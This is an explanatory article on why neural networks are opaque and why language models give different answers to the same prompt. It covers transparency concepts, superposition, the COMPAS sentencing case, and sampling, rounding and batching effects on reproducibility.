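# Opaque and non-deterministic neural networks, and the demand for explainable AI

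## What a neural network is and what people ask to know about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations arranged in layers. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the coefficients in those calculations, which are called weights. Neural networks recognise faces, translate, write software and estimate whether a borrower will repay, but their outputs are hard to account for. Someone can see every number in a network and still not find the reason for one decision, a problem researchers call opacity. Some networks also give different answers to the same question, which is called non-determinism. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field and policy aim of giving people understandable reasons for AI systems' outputs.

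### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer at a bank could write a rule that refuses a loan to anyone who earns under 20,000 a year or has missed three payments. The code then contains the reason for a refusal, and a person chose that reason. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-coded rules like these and could list the ones that contributed to a diagnosis.

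Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the developers of a neural network choose its general design, learning algorithm and data, but do not typically decide the final values of its weights. To that extent, they do not determine how the system solves its problem. Zednik counts this as a great advantage, because the learning algorithm often finds subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of. The same lack of control makes the network opaque.

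### A network small enough to work out by hand

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces any negative sum with zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two intermediate ("hidden") units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The network has six weights: 1 and −1 going into h1, −1 and 1 going into h2, and 1 and 1 going into y. For the input (3, 1), the first hidden unit computes 3 − 1 = 2. The second computes 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0 because the hidden units replace negative values with zero. The output is 2 + 0 = 2. For the input (1, 3), the hidden units' values swap and the output is again 2. The network computes the distance between its two inputs. If it didn't replace negative values with zero, the two sums would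 cancel and the output would be 0 for every input.

Training sets the weights. Suppose the weight from h1 to the output had started at 0.5. The input (3, 1) would then give 1, but the right answer is 2. The training algorithm measures the error, here (1 − 2)² = 1, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect it. For this weight the slope is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and, if nothing else changes, the output rises from 1 to 1.8. The weight from h2 stays the same because h2 was 0 and did not affect the output. Training repeats such corrections over many examples, without anybody programming in the idea of distance.

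### The same arithmetic at full size

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the values set by training, nearly all of them weights. Reading them all at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years. About 104 billion are active each time the model runs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot made the model by further training an earlier one, Kimi K3, as it announced on its Kimi website. The earlier model's card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 896 blocks of weights called experts, of which the model uses 16 for any one piece of text.

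Those pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A model that predicts the next token can be used to make decisions. Teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe giving a model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of possible next words. If "positive" gets 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 (invented figures), sampling will return the wrong answer about one time in ten. An operator can have the program always choose the most likely token instead, though other sources of variation remain.

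Developers first train a language model by giving it existing text and adjusting its weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained a smaller predecessor, with 1 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Developers then train the model further by rewarding outputs that do well on set tasks.

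Run time, also called inference, is the stage at which people use the trained model to get answers. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during this stage. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) point out in *Interpretable to Whom?* that after a company deletes someone's personal data at their request, a network trained on that data will therefore behave exactly as before until the company retrains it.

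### A refused loan and four questions

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan. A teller enters the applicant's income, date of birth and home address into a system built around a neural network, which the bank's supplier trained on the records of earlier borrowers. The system returns a risk value of 0.794. An employee in the back office considers that high and refuses the loan. The outline and the risk value come from Zednik, and the roles of the people involved come from Tomsett and colleagues. This network would be far smaller than a language model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the applicant would have the same questions if the bank had used one.

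There are four of them, and public argument tends to fold them all into a demand for "an explanation".

- **What happened?** The answer is a record: the data that the teller entered, the version of the model, the value it returned, the cut-off that the bank applied, and who acted on the result and when.
- **Why did it happen?** The answer is an explanation of how those inputs led to 0.794 and not to some lower value.
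- **Was it right?** The answer is a justification, which measures the refusal against a standard such as discrimination law or the bank's own lending policy.
- **Who answers for it?** This is the question of accountability, an identifiable party's duty to answer for a system's decisions and bear the consequences.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If the network had learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, that might accurately explain the refusal, but it would also be strong evidence that the refusal was unjustified. If the teller had typed the date of birth as day, month, year when the system expected the year first, the record would be enough to reveal the mistake, without anyone examining the network's weights. A refusal can also meet every standard that the bank and the law apply even though no one can explain how the network reached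 it.

Accountability is the least clear-cut of the four. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that without transparency it becomes very difficult to understand who is responsible when a machine misbehaves. This argument is persuasive when the bank, the software supplier and the teller blame one another and someone has to trace the fault. It is weaker when a law or contract already names the responsible party, because the bank can then owe the applicant an answer, and perhaps compensation, for a decision it cannot explain.

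### Transparent to whom, and for what

The applicant wants to challenge the refusal or do better next time. To do that, they need to know, in ordinary terms, which facts counted against the application, such as income, debts or perhaps an error in the file. They don't need to know how the software encodes income. Zednik concludes from this that making a system transparent to many of the people concerned has little to do with looking inside it, which fits poorly with the image of the black box. These people need to know which features of the world the system's inputs and outputs represent.

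Developers have to look inside the network. If a lawyer tells the supplier that the system must stop treating birthplace as a sign of risk, an engineer has to find what carries that association in the network and change it, preferably without making the system worse at other things. A list of the three factors that counted most against one applicant would be little help to the engineer.

In an audit, someone other than a system's builders examines it against a stated standard. An auditor checking for discrimination needs results for many applicants, because a fair system and a biased one might both refuse a particular foreign-born applicant with a low income. The auditor therefore compares groups, or submits pairs of applications that differ only in birthplace, and can learn a good deal without anyone explaining an individual refusal.

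To decide a single loan dispute, a court needs a reliable record, the legal standard, some evidence that the reasons the bank gives are the ones that produced the decision, and a defendant who owed the applicant a duty. Tomsett and colleagues group auditors, financial regulators, appeal lawyers and tribunal members under one role, which they call examiners. This grouping is convenient, but it hides a difference, because a statistical pattern that answers the auditor's question may not establish whether this applicant should have had the loan.

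These people can also want incompatible things. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. The lender then has a motive, sometimes a legitimate one, to withhold information that applicants could use.

A system is transparent when a given person can get the knowledge about it that they need for a given purpose. Researchers use the related terms differently. Zednik treats opacity as relative, so a system is opaque only to a particular person, depending on what that person does not know. Tomsett and colleagues use "transparency" for information about a system's internal workings and training data, and make "interpretability" depend on the person. In practice, either way, nobody can say whether the bank's system is transparent until they have settled who is asking and for what purpose.

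Survey evidence supports both halves of the definition. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI tools, 94 people who build such tools and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. One likely reason is that much of the published material reaches only specialists. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's tests and known risks, compared with 73% of builders. Users' needs also varied with the purpose of the query. When asked to pick the three most useful features, 12% of users chose a statement of what the system should and should not be used for if the query was low-stakes, while 44% of the same group chose it for a health query.

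The survey measured what people believed was available to them in tools like chatbots, and none of its scenarios put anyone in the position of our applicant. It also gives a reason not to overstate the differences between roles, since users, builders and policymakers largely agreed that accurate output and the protection of personal data mattered most to them when using AI. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) similarly describes an earlier interview study in which people took on the viewpoints of other roles at different times. For example, a software engineer whose own bank turns down a loan has an applicant's questions.

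### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

If the bank decides that it owes the applicant reasons, it can replace the network with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. *Transparency* (2017) gives the example of a short decision list, a series of if-then rules that the reader checks from the top. Or the bank can keep the network and use a second algorithm to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the network's output made after the fact.

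The six-weight network is small enough to try both on. Anyone who reads its three formulas can see that it computes a distance, and can then predict its output for any pair of numbers. If the formulas are hidden, an explainer can only vary the inputs and watch the output. Starting from (3, 1), raising x1 by one changes the output from 2 to 3, while raising x2 by one changes it from 2 to 1. The explainer reports that x1 pushes the result up and x2 pushes it down. This is correct for (3, 1), but both statements are false at (1, 3), where a larger x1 brings the numbers closer together and a larger x2 moves them apart. An applicant who received the report as a general account of how the system works would be misled, because it is only true for some inputs.

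*Transparency* says the benefits it lists depend on explanations being faithful, which means conveying a true understanding without hiding important details. An interpretable model has an advantage here because people can read the same model that produced the decision. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) argues that even an inherently interpretable model needs translating, because somebody has to decide how to present the information to the person who asked. A credit analyst can easily understand a decision list that uses the condition "revolving utilisation above 0.6", but the applicant needs the bank to explain that this means using more than 60% of the limit on a credit card.

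## Opacity: why access to every weight does not explain a decision

If the bank gave the refused loan applicant a file containing every weight in its network, the applicant would still not know why the system returned 0.794. An engineer with the same file might not know either, though for a different reason. Opacity, in the broad sense of a person's inability to know or understand how a system gets from input to output, has several causes, and a remedy for one often does not address another.

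### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, described three causes of opacity in 2016. A company or government may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical training to read it. The system may also calculate in a way that does not match how people reason, so that even experts with full access cannot understand it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell's account of this mismatch, in which machine learning optimises in a very large number of dimensions, one for each quantity that can vary, and this conflicts with "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

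Disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy without being public, since a court can order a company to show its formula to an expert who promises confidentiality. Teaching can address a lack of training, but someone contesting a loan decision will usually do better with an adviser who can explain the system. Neither disclosure nor teaching helps with mismatch, which requires replacing the system with one that people can follow or doing the research to find out what it has learned.

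The bank's network may be opaque in all three ways. The supplier treats the weights as a trade secret, the applicant couldn't read them, and the engineer who can read them can't find the reason for the decision in them. A law that forced the supplier to publish the weights would remove only the secrecy.

### What a person would have to know

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. A formula kept as a trade secret is opaque to an applicant assessed with it, but not essentially opaque, because its owner could disclose it. Humphreys thought most scientific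 simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "opacity" to mean either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people dealing with it. Humphreys' definition connects the two, since the limits of human minds make the size of a computation a problem. Its weakness is that it treats opacity as all or nothing. One unknown relevant step makes a process opaque, so a pocket calculator may be opaque to most of its users. It is more useful to treat opacity as a matter of degree.

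Creel also objects that speed is irrelevant. Even a simple calculation runs too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can examine the logs afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, because checking a long computation line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who finished might not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributed.

Creel therefore separates three things that a person might know:

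- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate modellers can lose it when they add local fixes that make a program work for no theoretical reason.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, used two standard software packages to compute the same model, and found coding errors only by comparing the results.
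- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would discover that by reading the program.

A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. With a small neural network, an observer who has the weights and the input can trace every unit's response and still not know why the network classified an image correctly. Creel concludes that the observer lacks functional transparency.

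*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) identified three criteria in use for model transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers.

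These vocabularies overlap without matching exactly:

| What a person lacks | Related terms | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the system | Burrell's secrecy | Disclosure, publicly or in confidence |
| The skill to read it | Burrell's lack of technical literacy | Teaching or expert advice |
| The overall rule it follows | Burrell's mismatch; Creel's functional transparency | A simpler model, or research that finds the rule |
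| The role of each part | Creel's structural transparency; Lipton's decomposability | Maps of the code; inputs with plain meanings |
| Time to work through it all | Lipton's simulatability; Humphreys' essential opacity | A smaller model |
| The facts of one run | Creel's run transparency | Logs of data, model version and hardware |
| Assurance about training | Lipton's algorithmic transparency | A learning method with proven properties |

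A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats Lipton's notions as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions. Anyone can work out 0.3a + 0.7b by hand, so the model is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable if nobody knows what a and b measure, because its parts then have no intuitive explanation. The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has also changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. Any neural network with published weights and code would seem to qualify, although Lipton used the term for something deep networks lacked. A regulation that required "algorithmic transparency" without defining it could have either meaning.

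### Why reading the weights is not enough

Two of the mechanisms behind this mismatch appear even in the six-weight network that computes the distance between its two inputs.

Inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Raising x1 increases this network's output at (3, 1) but reduces it at (1, 3). The effect of a weight also depends on the inputs. Doubling the weight from x1 to the hidden unit h1 raises the output from 2 to 5 at (3, 1) but doesn't change it at (1, 3), where h1 stays at 0, so no fixed statement of what that weight contributes is true for every input.

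In effect, this network contains two formulas, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, and the input determines which one applies. A network with 30 such hidden units has 2³⁰ (just over a billion) conceivable combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own formula. Many of them may never occur, but a list of those that do could still be far too long to read. In the bank's network, income might matter a great deal for applicants with large debts and hardly at all for the rest. People can understand one interaction like that, but they can't keep track of millions at once.

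The other mechanism is that a unit's position in the list has no meaning. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing in 1990 that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's function. Swapping h1 and h2 changes the four weights leading into them from 1, −1, −1, 1 to −1, 1, 1, −1, but every output stays the same. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) puts the number of possible orders for a layer of M units at M! (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), which is a 158-digit number for 100 units. Rescaling adds more variants, because multiplying the weights into h1 by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten also leaves every output unchanged.

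*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) notes that reordering units changes how two models compare weight by weight but doesn't change either model's predictions. An auditor who compared two files of weights could find differences almost everywhere between networks that behave identically. Reordering alone doesn't hide anything, since the small network is just as readable with its units swapped. But the auditor can't rely on finding the weight for income at the same numbered position in every network.

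### Many concepts in few units

A network's decisions would be easier to explain if each unit stood for one concept. Researchers first tried to take networks apart by individual units (which they call neurons) or by layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that this failed because single neurons, in brains as well as in artificial networks, seem to respond to several kinds of thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names, depending on the context, so someone who knows that the neuron was active still knows little about why.

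A leading explanation is superposition. In this research, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. A network can represent a feature as a direction, a particular combination of values across many units. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in small networks that had to store five artificial features in two numbers. When the features were usually present together, the trained network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

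The pentagon's geometry explains why rarity matters. The five features, A to E in order around the pentagon, have directions 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the stored point lies along its direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, A reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. Replacing negatives with zero removes the −0.81s, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers A correctly.

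When A and C are present together, their directions partly cancel, and the two stored numbers are exactly those that B alone would produce at strength 0.62. The two cases cannot be told apart using those numbers. This confusion causes few errors if A and C rarely occur together, and accepting it allows the network to represent five features with two numbers. Larger layers have room for many more features. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

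Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can perform calculations in superposition as well as store information that way. Their example was the absolute value, which the six-weight network applies to x1 − x2. Someone who examined the units of a network that calculates in superposition one by one would find pieces of several calculations in each.

These results establish superposition in toy networks. For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Some evidence points towards it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that one team decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each with a single meaning, and another extracted roughly 34 million features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. But these counts partly reflect the method.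 According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on which features the researchers list, how much error they tolerate and what kind of decoder they use.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that disabling one "context neuron", a neuron that responds to a particular kind of text, increased prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Larger models may spread a concept over more neurons, although spare copies of the same neuron could also explain the smaller increase.

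Researchers also disagree about the overlaps. Elhage and colleagues treated them as interference, a side effect of storing more features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that directions for related features overlap because their meanings are related, based on a fairly small set of features that people had rated. If this is right, separating the overlapping features too cleanly would lose some of what the network had learned about how they are connected.

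### Four hard cases

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people who run it on their own machines can log everything that happens, which gives them run transparency that a customer of a closed service doesn't have. But calculating a single token takes roughly one multiplication for each active parameter. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 3,300 years, so the model fails the test of simulatability. Nobody has functional transparency either. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Publishing the weights is still valuable because outsiders can alter the network's internals and observe the effect, which is how much of the research on superposition is done.

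A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A tree with 10,000 nodes has about 5,000 end points, but if it is evenly balanced, each applicant answers only 12 or 13 questions. The bank could give the applicant a complete account of how the tree reached its result by printing those questions and answers.

However, nobody could understand the whole tree at once. For this reason, Lipton suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's size and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. Creel objects to calling a model transparent just because someone can follow one path through it. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what a person needs to know. One path is enough for our applicant, but a lawyer who wants to know how the bank treats foreign-born applicants needs the rest of the tree.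 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* avoids the problem by limiting the depth of its trees.

In a linear model, raising an input by one always changes the score by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. But with 5,000 inputs and ten seconds for each multiplication, a person would need nearly 14 hours to check one score. The weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs vaccination can seem to raise the risk of flu.

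Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, which often work with raw inputs that people recognise. This is right, but linear models have the large advantage that a bank can calculate exactly how many points each input added to an applicant's score and report the ten largest. This explains the score fully enough for many purposes, even if it is a poor guide to what causes people to default.

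**The COMPAS risk score.** COMPAS estimates how likely offenders are to commit new crimes. It is not a neural network but an actuarial tool, like those insurers use to rate groups of drivers. Its developer, Northpointe, treats its weighting of factors as a trade secret. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned the use of this undisclosed method in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. He was sentenced to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

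Loomis argued that nobody could check the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS calculated it. The court replied that Loomis had seen the score and could verify the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. That allowed him to challenge wrong data, such as a miscount of his arrests, but he had no way to find out whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women.

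The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to make them the deciding factor, and it required written warnings, including one about the undisclosed weighting. The ruling leaves open what a defendant could demand if a secret score did determine the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges' lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Lawyers for both sides had few answers about how it worked, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, even though, Abrahamson wrote, "The court needed all the help it could get." The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to the reference article *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

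In Humphreys' terms, the score was opaque to Loomis but not shown to be essentially opaque. Disclosing the formula might have been enough to remove that opacity, and researchers have matched the accuracy of COMPAS with much simpler models. But Creel uses risk scores like this one to illustrate run transparency, which the formula alone would not provide. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, a score that counts arrests will carry over that bias, and a reader of the formula won't see it without knowing how the data were produced.

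### Is it true that nobody understands it?

Nobody can fully explain in human terms how a large neural network works. No engineer can state the rules that determine which words a large language model produces, or list the concepts it uses and show how they combine.

Engineers know every arithmetic operation in a neural network, because they wrote the program that performs it, and they know the procedure that set the weights. Researchers have also explained some of the parts. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in an image-recognition network that clearly detect curves and that other researchers had studied in great detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have shown that some of the features found in models causally affect behaviour, which is stronger evidence than finding that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Researchers have since traced some computations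 through large language models.

A human loan officer is also opaque by Lipton's three tests, since nobody can step through the calculations in a brain. Banks have always relied on other evidence about their staff, such as their past decisions and the reasons they give. People can collect the same kinds of evidence about a network without fully explaining its weights, though the stated reasons may not be true. COMPAS was opaque in a different way, because Northpointe knew how the tool weighed its factors and chose not to tell the court.

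## Non-determinism at run time: why the same question gets different answers

A system that nobody can explain may still be repeatable. If the teller entered the refused application again, the bank would expect to get 0.794 again. But someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will often get two different answers. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, define non-determinism as a property of processes that can produce different outputs from the same inputs. Stochasticity is a property of non-deterministic processes whose outcomes people can reason about using probability theory.

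Rolling a fair die is stochastic. Nobody can predict the next roll, but sixes will come up about one time in six. A program whose result depends on what else the computer is doing can be non-deterministic without being stochastic, because there may be no stable probabilities. If someone tests a system by asking it the same question a hundred times when it is quiet, the frequencies of the different answers may not hold when it is busy.

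### A trained network is a fixed function

Neural networks can be deterministic, although people often describe them as random by nature. The six-weight network from earlier returns 2 for the input (3, 1) every time, and nothing in its formulas involves chance. The same is true of a standard large language model. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, a given text always leads to the same list of probabilities for the next token.

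Cooper and colleagues likewise describe a given trained model as deterministic and attribute the randomness to training, which can produce a different model each time. The variation users see at run time comes instead from the program that picks the tokens, the computer's rounding, other requests on the server, the hardware, and changes the provider makes.

### Sampling and temperature

The most obvious source is sampling, the deliberate random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. At temperature T, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

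The invented figures in the earlier example were 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", the wrong answer. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.81 and 0.01, which become 0.988 and 0.012 after rescaling, so the wrong answer comes up about once in 80 draws instead of once in ten. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, and after rescaling the wrong answer comes up one time in four. The formula is undefined at 0, so at that setting programs take the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

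Even sampling is repeatable in principle. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An operator who reuses the seed and changes nothing else will get the same draws.

Operators have reasons to keep the randomness. It gives variety in creative work, and removing it can hide how close a model's choice was. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and "negative" 0.45, it will still answer "positive" every time at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that language models express, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may reduce the variance of a test result only by introducing bias.

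Many customers can no longer set the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says the model ignores any custom temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says the same of Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for web programmers, calls silently ignoring the setting more dangerous than returning an error, because a programmer can go on adjusting a setting that does nothing.

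### Rounding

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, yet answers from hosted models still vary. Part of the reason is the way computers store numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a very large one can lose the small one entirely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives this pair of sums, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

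(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer can't store all the digits, so it rounds the bracket back to 1e20 and the subtraction gives zero. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition can give different totals depending on how the terms are grouped. In another of He's demonstrations, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all extremely close to the exact sum of zero.

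Language models make this worse by using short number formats to save memory and time. The common BF16 format stores 7 bits after the leading one, which gives between two and three decimal digits of precision. The longer FP32 format stores 23, which gives about seven. BF16 therefore rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1.

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time, so rounding alone does not cause variation. We also need to know why the order changes to explain why answers differ.

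### Other people's requests

A server that runs a language model handles many users at once by processing their requests in groups called batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four values to add up. The software splits a single row between two processors so that neither sits idle, but when there are four rows, each processor can take whole rows and add each one from left to right.

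Suppose the four values are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer rounds each result to three significant digits. If it splits the sum in two, it calculates (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4). The first bracket rounds to 1000 and the second is 8, so the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. If it adds from left to right instead, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000 at every step, so the total is 1000. The exact answer is 1012. The user's request was the same in both cases, and the results differed only because of how many other people were using the server.

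Batch invariance means that the answer to a request does not depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Most serving software lacks this property because it uses the fastest method for each calculation, and which method is fastest depends on the calculation's size.

On this account, parallel processing is not the usual cause, though it is often blamed. The popular explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), which run language models, do thousands of calculations at once and add the results in whatever order they finish. That can happen with an operation called an atomic add, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. As a check, He's article includes a short program that multiplies the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results match to the last bit despite the parallel work and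 rounding.

So a server is deterministic in the sense that it would produce exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. It is non-deterministic for a single user, who can repeat a question and get a different answer because the server is processing different requests alongside it. To prevent this, engineers have to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, but they don't have to give up parallel processing. Servers that use CPUs instead of GPUs need the same fix.

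### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words giving Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of the city. The 992 must have split repeatedly after that. When He replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The test used one prompt and one model, so we can't infer much about other questions from the figure of 80, but the before-and-after comparison is strong evidence about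 the cause.

He tested speed separately, with a smaller model writing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42.

### How one token redirects the rest

A difference in the last digit of a probability usually doesn't change which token is most likely, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The model then calculated every later token from different text in each run, so the answers could keep differing without any further rounding errors.

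Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly answers diverge. They ran 350 requests from chatbot conversations through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. Typically the first few hundred tokens of the two answers matched, and some answers matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs matched for very few tokens, if any, before the next. The study compared wording, so some of the diverging answers may still have meant the same thing.

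Long answers are therefore more likely to vary between runs than short ones. Models that write out long reasoning before answering are the most affected, because a small difference near the start can lead to a different line of argument and a different conclusion.

### Hardware and precision

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested how much such numerical errors affect scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. When run in BF16, one of the models, a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, varied in accuracy by up to 9% on a mathematics competition, and its answers varied in length by around 9,000 tokens.

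The 9% is a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, on a competition with only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the typical spread was under three problems. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Individual answers were far less stable than the average score. In BF16, more than 90% of them differed in wording somewhere across the set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

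Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from this study as an example of the mistaken explanation that parallel processing causes the non-determinism. The study's measurements don't depend on that explanation, because the researchers changed the batch size and hardware and recorded the results.

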